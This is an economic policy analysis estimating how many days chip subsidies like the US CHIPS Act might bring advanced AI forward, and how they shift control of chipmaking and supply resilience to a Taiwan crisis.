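If AI systems can do research, they might choose experiments so well that developers need to run fewer, which would make extra chips matter less. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for evidence in how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between researchers and compute from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, so the companies' response should show how easily compute and researchers can replace each other.

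Whitfill and Wu's finding on whether compute can replace researchers depended entirely on how they measured compute. When they used the total amount available for research, compute and researchers could readily replace each other, but when they used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, neither could replace the other at all. They had only 27 observations, and assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of nine times training compute for OpenAI, so the data can't show which result is right.

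More recent evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. This is evidence against at least the strict form of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's assumption that only compute limits algorithmic progress.

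AI progress could eventually keep accelerating even if companies added no more chips or researchers. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that this would happen only if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI ability, made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimated that the actual figure was about 9 percent and rising.

More chips would still save some time during such an acceleration. Suppose AI systems working with a fixed amount of compute would need 12 months to get from matching the best human researchers to far surpassing them. With 10 percent more compute, they could run up to 10 percent more experiments and copies of themselves, and finish in about 11 months. With 2 percent more, they would finish about a week early. If the process took six months instead, the extra compute would save half as much time.

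### What if compute growth slows?

A lasting slowdown in compute growth would delay advanced AI by far more than a small increase in chip supply could bring it forward. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker studied METR's "time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while OpenAI's research compute also grew at a steady rate. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

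They tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. Time horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, although the gains shrank somewhat for the largest models. This supports the link between training compute and ability, but the test doesn't show whether algorithms depend on experiments.

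Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that can complete them 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than under the old trend. These delays should be shorter if AI systems take over much of the research.

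A chips act would recover little of the time lost to such a slowdown unless it raised the growth rate of compute. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, progress that would have taken five years would take ten. At the slower rate, 2 percent more chips would recover only ten days. If a subsidy raised growth from 2 to 2.1 times a year for ten years, AI would end up about eight months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. A single round of grants can't do this, because the extra capacity would have to keep growing as a share of world supply, but an open-ended tax credit comes closer.

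### How forecasting models treat chips

The AI Futures Project's model takes chips into account. It first estimates the effective compute needed for an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025). The original version based this estimate on METR's time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe two newer methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

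More chips increase effective compute directly by allowing larger training runs, and indirectly by allowing more experiments. The model calculates how fast algorithms improve from experiments, coding work, and "research taste", or skill in choosing and interpreting experiments. Most of the progress in most of the simulations comes from software, but much of it might not happen without more compute, because experiments need chips. The model's creators list limits on chip production among the reasons progress could slow.

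Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the whole economy. Companies invest in compute, which lets AI automate more work. This automation raises economic output, which pays for more investment. A chips act that made compute cheaper would speed up this loop slightly, because the same investment would buy more of it. With typical settings, the model gives 2034 as the arrival date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Epoch AI warns that such results depend on the model's assumptions and are not Epoch AI's own forecasts.

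National chip subsidies are small compared with the investment modelled in GATE. In an early result from Epoch AI, the best level of investment in compute could exceed 10 percent of world GDP, or more than $10 trillion a year. The US CHIPS Act's entire $39 billion for factories would be less than 0.4 percent of that. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

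This comparison understates what subsidies could do when fabs are the main limit, because fabs cost much less than the data centres their chips fill. TSMC's worldwide investment budget for 2026 is only about $62 billion. In principle, a government could add a noticeable amount of fab capacity for a small fraction of what AI companies spend, but only if it funded capacity that companies would not have built anyway.

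### Will the fabs open before advanced AI arrives?

TSMC's first Arizona fab took more than three and a half years from groundbreaking to production. At that pace, a fab begun in December 2026 would start production in mid-2030. Its chips would then need packaging, and Epoch AI estimates that AI chips take another three to six months to go from sale to operation. Developers can build the data centres in the meantime, since even the largest take only about two years.

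The table compares this date with several forecasts. Lifland and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project. The other 2026 forecasts come from two pieces by Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* and *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. The second gives the views of the researcher Ege Erdil.

| Source | Milestone | Date | Production by then from a fab begun in December 2026 |
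|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 | None |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | A few months at most |
| GATE, typical settings | AGI | 2034 | About four years |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) | About ten years |

If Lifland and colleagues are right, only fabs that are already open can affect when the first milestone is reached. TSMC's first Arizona fab already makes some AI chips, so subsidies may have a slight effect, but much of its output would probably have come from Taiwan otherwise.

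Fabs that open later could still affect what happens after 2027. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, AI takes over research but its progress slows until developers get more compute. In those cases, subsidised fabs that opened in 2030 could bring superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) slightly sooner.

Erdil, who started the GATE project, also gives about a 20 percent chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. So even someone whose median forecast is 2040 can think it fairly likely that a fab started now will open too late.

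If advanced AI is a long way off, subsidies will have more time to work, and compute will probably be growing more slowly, so extra chips would bring its arrival forward by more days. But a 3 nm fab that opens in 2030 will be several process nodes behind the frontier by 2040, and by then chipmakers might have built the same capacity without subsidies. The extra chips from one round of subsidies would probably matter most in the first few years after the fabs opened.

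### Three scenarios for one chips act

The scenarios below apply to the US CHIPS Act, including its tax credit. They assume that subsidised American fabs will make 16 percent of the world's leading-edge chips, equal to Arizona's share of the capacity TSMC is adding this decade after adjusting for higher American building costs ($85 billion ÷ $530 billion). They also assume, as a rough guess, that half of all leading-edge wafers go into AI chips.

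rise in AI chip supply = 16% × share that is additional × (AI's share of the extra wafers ÷ 50%)

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the fabs' output that is additional worldwide | 2% | 10% | 25% |
| Share of the extra wafers used for AI | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Rise in AI chip supply | 0.16% | 1.6% | 8% |
| Yearly growth in compute | 3× | 2.5× | 1.5× |
| Year when most of the capacity is open | 2032 | 2030 | 2028 |
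| Gain if advanced AI arrives well after that year | Half a day | 6 days | 10 weeks |
| Gain if it arrives in 2027 | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |

The middle scenario seems the most realistic, though it may be slightly too high. It assumes that memory makers and packaging plants can keep up with the extra wafers, and that leading developers get their usual share of the finished chips.

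The high scenario is unlikely because its assumptions don't fit together well. If compute grows by only half each year because AI companies have stopped increasing their spending, TSMC will probably have spare capacity, and subsidised fabs will add little. The scenario is more plausible if growth is slow because chips are scarce. Even then, it would take years for the extra chips to bring advanced AI forward by the full ten weeks. With sales growing by half each year, an 8 percent rise in output would raise the world's stock of AI chips by less than 3 percent after one year and about 6 percent after four.

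The act's research money could bring advanced AI forward by a few more days. The earlier estimate, which counted all $11 billion as additional, was that the money could bring a two-year process node forward by 16 days. Nvidia's figures suggest that each new node makes its AI chips about 1.36 times as fast, or about 0.7 percent faster for every 16 days of those two years. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a 0.7 percent improvement would bring advanced AI forward by just under three days. The true gain is probably smaller because some awards were cancelled.

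Several countries' programmes together would have a larger effect. If five chips acts each raised the supply of AI chips by 1.6 percent, the total increase would be about 8 percent, equal to about a month of growth at 2.5-fold a year. This estimate is generous because the programmes compete for the same chipmakers and machines.

All these gains also depend on when advanced AI arrives. If there is a 50% chance that it arrives before most of the fabs open, the average gain in the middle scenario falls from six days to about three.

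## Do chip subsidies spread or concentrate control of advanced AI?

Subsidies that bring advanced AI only days closer could still change who controls it. Chips acts are spreading leading-edge factories across more countries, but TSMC's share of the foundry business keeps growing, and five American companies own most of the computing power for AI. The new factories also give AI developers some protection against a war or blockade that cuts off Taiwan. Averaged over futures with and without such a disruption, that protection may bring advanced AI forward by about as much time as the extra chips do.

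### Who makes, designs and owns AI chips?

The table separates where the factories are from which companies run them, design the chips and own the finished hardware. TrendForce's forecast of factory locations appears in *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a Taiwanese government book. TSMC's latest share comes from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), and its earlier share comes from *Reshoring and Restoring*, a report by the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies. Nvidia's share comes from Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), and the ownership figures come from Epoch AI.

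| | Measure | Largest share | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory location | Advanced chipmaking capacity | Taiwan, 68% in 2021 | 56% forecast for 2030 |
| Manufacturer | Foundry revenue, second quarter of 2026 | TSMC, 72.5% | Up from 58% in the third quarter of 2023 |
| Chip designer | AI chip market, 2026 | Nvidia, about 70% | Expected to fall |
| Owner | World AI compute, end of 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, 71% combined | Up from 63% in early 2024 |

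The OECD's *The chip landscape* gives more recent figures on location, using a broader definition. In September 2025 Taiwan could process 1.55 million wafers a month (in 200 mm equivalents) for logic chips below 20 nm, compared with 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China. Companies were planning or building capacity for another 0.62 million in the United States and 0.47 million in Taiwan. If they finish everything, American capacity will rise from 54 to 72 percent of Taiwan's.

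Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the percentage shares:

index = (first share)² + (second share)² + (third share)² + …

In their October 2025 slides, Goldberg and colleagues plot an index of how concentrated the chip industry is among countries over roughly two decades. The index would be 10,000 if one country had the whole industry. It appears to have risen from 646 to 2,735, the equivalent of going from about 15 equal countries to fewer than four. The chart covers the chip industry in general, and it is unclear from the label whether the shares are of capacity, output or sales.

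Leading-edge production is more concentrated than that, but it is spreading out across countries. TrendForce's country shares give an index of about 5,000 for 2021 and 3,800 for 2030. Over part of the same period, concentration among foundry companies increased, from an index of about 3,600 in late 2023 to at least 5,300 in mid-2026. Part of that increase comes from the high prices of AI chips, since the company index is based on shares of revenue rather than wafers.

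A new TSMC fab in Arizona would lower the index for countries but not the index for companies, because TSMC would own the capacity in either place. Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a public laboratory, expects Taiwan to have 61 percent of world capacity at 6 nm and below in 2029 and the United States 16 percent. If TSMC put another 10 percent of world capacity in Arizona instead of Taiwan, the index for countries would fall from about 4,200 to 3,500. Nvidia would still sell the finished chips to the same customers.

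Chip design is becoming less concentrated with little help from subsidies. Tom's Hardware reports that servers with custom AI chips, such as Google's TPUs, will make up 27.8 percent of AI server shipments in 2026. Custom chip shipments are growing by 44.6 percent this year, compared with 16.1 percent for general-purpose AI chips from companies like Nvidia. But TSMC makes the custom chips for all the biggest cloud companies, so the new designers have not brought in a new manufacturer. Many of these designers are also the largest owners of compute. Google holds about 25 percent of all AI compute sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of that comes from its own chips, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*.

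The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that train the best models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. The figure for Google DeepMind could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google does not publish how it divides its chips between research, products and cloud customers.

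Chip subsidies can make AI chips more affordable only if they increase world supply, so moving the same output to another country does not help smaller developers. During a shortage, the richest buyers get most of the chips by paying more or signing long contracts. Extra supply should therefore help smaller developers most when it shortens the wait for chips.

### Do subsidies help the leaders or their challengers?

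The US tax credit gives the most money to the companies that invest the most. By the earlier estimate, TSMC could receive up to $43 billion in US support by 2030, most of it from the credit. Foundries' unit costs also fall as they produce more, so a leader that expands with public money can extend its advantage.

The American Economic Liberties Project warned that the market power of TSMC and of American chip designers could make the CHIPS Act less effective. Later events partly support this warning. Intel and Samsung have struggled to find customers for their American fabs, while TSMC's share of foundry revenue has risen by more than 14 percentage points. But the AI boom would have raised TSMC's share anyway, and even $43 billion in subsidies over several years is small compared with TSMC's revenue.

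Subsidies can also keep challengers in business. Goldberg and colleagues argue that governments may have good reason to support their chipmakers even when companies already fully account for what they will learn from production. Without support, the industry tends to concentrate in a few places, which makes the supply chain more fragile.

Two subsidised challengers, Rapidus and Intel, could make production of 2 nm chips less concentrated. ITRI expects TSMC to have 53 percent of world capacity for these chips in 2029, Samsung 19 percent, Rapidus 16 percent and Intel 12 percent. The concentration index would then be about 3,600. If Rapidus and Intel dropped out and nobody replaced their capacity, it would be about 6,100.

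The forecast is probably too favourable to the challengers. ITRI made it in October 2025 from companies' announced plans, assuming that every company would carry them out. If Rapidus's 16 percent represents the 25,000 wafers a month it reportedly plans, the forecast implies only about 83,000 for TSMC, or roughly three fabs' worth. TSMC has since expanded its plans. If it reaches 200,000 wafers a month and the others stay the same, Rapidus's share falls to 9 percent, Intel's falls to 7 percent and the index rises to about 5,600. The challengers' capacity is also only potential competition, because Intel uses most of its capacity for its own processors and Rapidus has yet to show that it can make chips reliably in volume.

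China's subsidies have done more to create a competitor, at least in sales. SMIC had 5.4 percent of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, almost as much as Samsung's 5.9 percent, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). Most of SMIC's sales come from older chips, and ITRI expects it to have only 3 percent of world capacity at 4–6 nm in 2029. Still, each AI chip it makes reduces US influence over Chinese developers. Within China, however, the subsidies have made many chip designers dependent on one foundry, so the government has great influence over which of them can grow.

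Subsidies may spread memory production geographically without adding a manufacturer. The OECD puts planned US additions to DRAM and flash memory capacity at 1.71 million wafers a month, second only to South Korea's 2.36 million. Micron accounts for more of the planned US expansion than any other chipmaker. If all of this capacity is built, the United States will become one of the five largest memory producers, but AI companies will still buy nearly all their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the same three suppliers.

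### How much influence does the money buy?

The conditions on a grant can affect much more production than the grant pays for. The CHIPS Act bars recipients from significantly expanding advanced chipmaking in China for ten years, and the Commerce Department can demand the money back if they do. SK Hynix accepted an American subsidy worth a tiny fraction of its profits for one packaging plant in Indiana, and the conditions limit its expansion in the Chinese city of Wuxi, where it makes a large share of its DRAM. American export controls already restricted what it could install there, which reduces the added effect of the grant's conditions.

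A government's stake in a company can give it less formal power than the size of the stake suggests. When the US government took its stake in Intel, it accepted no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. Japan, by contrast, planned to take a "golden share" in Rapidus, which would let it veto major decisions such as a foreign takeover. Governments can also pressure companies informally, especially when they decide on those companies' export licences, tariffs and public contracts. This makes it hard to tell how much of their influence comes from the shares.

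The United States would control exports of AI chips even if it had no subsidised fabs. Nvidia designs most of them in California, and foundries everywhere depend on American machines and software. The US government used this dependence to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei in Taiwan. Factories in the United States mainly give the government more influence in an emergency, when it can use the Defense Production Act to make companies fill its orders first.

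In January 2025 the Biden administration used this power to cap AI chip exports to most countries. The Trump administration later dropped the caps and made deals with individual governments. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes one that would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Even if each chip were only as fast as an H100, a year's imports would equal 29 percent of the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025. However, early reports said that American companies would get about four-fifths of the chips for their own data centres there, so the UAE could host most of this compute without controlling it.

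### Will other countries find it easier to get AI chips?

Subsidies could widen access to advanced AI by lowering chip prices and giving buyers more choice of supplier. Goldberg and colleagues point out that foreign buyers benefit if subsidies lead to better products or lower costs, even when the subsidised foundry shares none of its knowledge. If Rapidus or Intel succeeded, a country that could not get chips from TSMC would also have another possible supplier. Export controls would limit this choice, because both companies use American technology.

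China could offer an alternative supply of advanced chips outside American control. Egan argues that the United States risks driving its partners to such suppliers if it relies too much on restrictions, and notes that even some close allies want compute from non-American companies. SMIC cannot yet make enough advanced chips for China's own designers, so large exports are unlikely in the next few years. They would become more likely if China's new lithography machines worked in volume production.

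Other effects of subsidies could narrow access. Governments often want their own companies to benefit first, and local content rules can keep knowledge and sales at home. In Balsinde's summary of a 2025 talk by Pinelopi Goldberg, the host listed creating choke points against other countries among the strategic motives for industrial policy. A government that depends less on foreign fabs also has less to fear from retaliation when it restricts exports. Poorer countries can't afford to respond with large subsidies of their own.

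Egan recommends keeping the most advanced AI training in the United States and its closest allies while supplying less powerful compute to partners elsewhere. This would let more countries run AI models without giving them control over the best ones. Subsidised American fabs fit easily into this policy because the government could allow wide chip sales and still decide who gets the largest clusters.

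Chip subsidies seem likely to widen access slightly for American allies, which can buy from more places and have some bargaining power of their own. The subsidies probably do little for everyone else unless world chip output rises.

### What would a crisis over Taiwan do to chip supply?

Chipmaking concentrates in a few places because companies gain from being near specialised workers and suppliers. Bown and Wang suggest that this concentration may have gone too far, since a drought, pandemic or war in one place could now interrupt supplies to the whole world. A war or blockade would be the most serious such interruption for AI.

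Published estimates of the cost of a conflict over Taiwan mostly cover the whole economy. FSInsight's *A Chip on Every Shoulder* (2025), an investment newsletter, links to a 2024 Bloomberg article on a simulated Chinese blockade that put $5 trillion at risk. Bloomberg Economics also estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10 percent of global GDP. The most useful figure for chips comes from a 2021 study by the US chip industry association and Boston Consulting Group, which found that replacing Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion. The cost would be higher today because TSMC has since added many expensive fabs.

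A crisis in Taiwan would stop most production of new AI processors. TSMC makes nearly all the AI chips designed by Nvidia and the cloud companies. Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs expects the island to have about 85 percent of TSMC's advanced capacity in 2030 and about 80 percent in 2036, with the rest in the United States. The ministry has an interest in showing that Taiwan will remain essential, and it made this forecast before TSMC enlarged its American plan in July 2026. TSMC expects Arizona to eventually have about 30 percent of its capacity at 2 nm and below.

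A blockade of Taiwan could disrupt TSMC's chip production without damaging any fabs. Finished chips are light enough to leave by air, but Taiwan imports almost all its fuel, and TSMC needs a steady supply of electricity, chemicals and spare parts. Data centres elsewhere would continue to run, so AI companies would still have their current models and could keep improving their algorithms. They would mainly lose the rapid growth in compute.

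### How much time could fabs elsewhere save?

The average value of this insurance is a simple product:

time saved = chance of a crisis × progress lost × share of the loss avoided

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance over five years of a crisis that sets AI back by 24 months, and that fabs outside Taiwan would prevent 20 percent of that delay. On average, the fabs would prevent 0.10 × 24 × 0.20 = 0.48 months of delay, or about 15 days. They would prevent almost five months if the crisis happened and none if it didn't. All three inputs are illustrative assumptions.

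Fifteen days is more than twice the six days that the CHIPS Act's extra chips would save in the middle scenario of the previous section. Relocating a fab has no value in that calculation, but it does here, because a fab that TSMC builds in Arizona instead of Taiwan can keep working during a crisis even if it adds nothing to world output in normal times.

| Case | Chance of a crisis | Progress lost | Loss avoided | Average saving |
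|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 10% | 24 months | 20% | 15 days |
| Crisis less likely | 2% | 24 months | 20% | 3 days |
| Crisis more likely | 30% | 24 months | 20% | 44 days |
| Algorithms keep improving | 10% | 13 months | 20% | 8 days |
| Overseas fabs barely work alone | 10% | 24 months | 5% | 4 days |
| Overseas fabs replace much more | 10% | 24 months | 40% | 29 days |

The 13-month case assumes that compute stops growing for two years while algorithms still become three times as efficient each year. Compute normally grows 3.75-fold a year and accounts for about 55 percent of the combined progress, so developers lose about 55 percent of 24 months. The loss would be closer to 24 months if better algorithms depend on having more chips for experiments.

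Subsidies account for only part of any time saved, because tariffs and customer demand also brought TSMC to Arizona. If subsidies explain half of its capacity there, they save about a week of the 15 days. The insurance is also worth very little if advanced AI arrives in 2027, because a 10 percent chance over five years is about 2 percent a year.

Moving fabs abroad might make a crisis more likely. Some people believe that the world's dependence on Taiwanese chips protects the island, because an attack would hurt China too and give the United States a strong reason to intervene. FSInsight notes that TSMC's expansion abroad has implications for this "silicon shield". If fabs abroad avoided 20 percent of the loss from a crisis, a rise in the chance of a crisis from 10 to 12.5 percent would cancel the whole benefit (0.125 × 0.8 = 0.10). But there is little evidence on whether the shield deters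 an attack, and Taiwan will still have most of TSMC's capacity for many years.

### Could the overseas fabs run without Taiwan?

The 20 percent assumption is slightly optimistic even if the American fabs work normally. Suppose TSMC makes all AI processors, Arizona has 15 percent of its advanced capacity, and the site continues to make AI chips at the rate it did before the crisis. If the past year's chips make up 60 percent of the world's stock of AI compute, as in the previous section, the stock after two years would be:

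1 + (2 × 0.60 × 0.15) = 1.18 times its starting level

In normal times, the stock would grow by that much in 2.2 months, so the Arizona fabs would recover about 9 percent of a 24-month loss. If they doubled their output of AI chips by making fewer phone chips and other products, they would recover four months, or 17 percent. If Arizona had 30 percent of TSMC's capacity, the fabs would recover 17–30 percent of the loss, depending on whether they made that switch.

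These figures assume that somebody can package the chips, which would be difficult in the United States before Amkor's Arizona plant opens in 2028. Intel's packaging site in New Mexico could take some of the work, but it would need time to adapt its lines to other companies' chips. If packaging delays held up production for nine of the 24 months, the fabs would recover only 6–11 percent of the loss. With a 10 percent chance of a crisis, the average saving would be four to eight days.

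HBM supply could also be a problem. South Korea makes most of it, and a war might disrupt shipping there or involve the country directly. Micron's new American fabs would be especially valuable in that case, as long as the company could also stack the memory outside Asia.

Parts and materials may be easier to replace than packaging, because factories can store some of them. *Taiwan at the Core* reports that several Taiwanese chemical and materials companies plan to invest in the United States, but most will move only part of their production. GlobalWafers, a Taiwanese maker of blank silicon wafers, is going further with a plan to invest about $7.5 billion. Subsidizing these suppliers could improve resilience more than subsidizing an extra fab that stops when its stock of chemicals runs out.

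TSMC's engineers may be the hardest thing to replace. Staff in Arizona can run processes they already know, but the company develops new ones in Taiwan and brings them into volume production there first. In a long crisis, the American fabs could keep making existing chips while progress on new process nodes slowed. Intel, Samsung and Rapidus have their own engineers, which makes them more useful as insurance than their current share of AI chips suggests. Customers would still have to redesign their chips for a new manufacturer's process, which usually takes a year or more.

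A crisis could also change which country leads in AI. China's SMIC does not depend on Taiwan's fabs, although it would probably face tougher sanctions. Suppose American developers begin with four times as much compute as Chinese developers. If American compute stopped growing and Chinese compute doubled each year, the American lead would disappear in two years. If 15 percent of TSMC's capacity kept working in Arizona and packaging were not delayed, American developers would still have 18–36 percent more compute than Chinese developers after two years.
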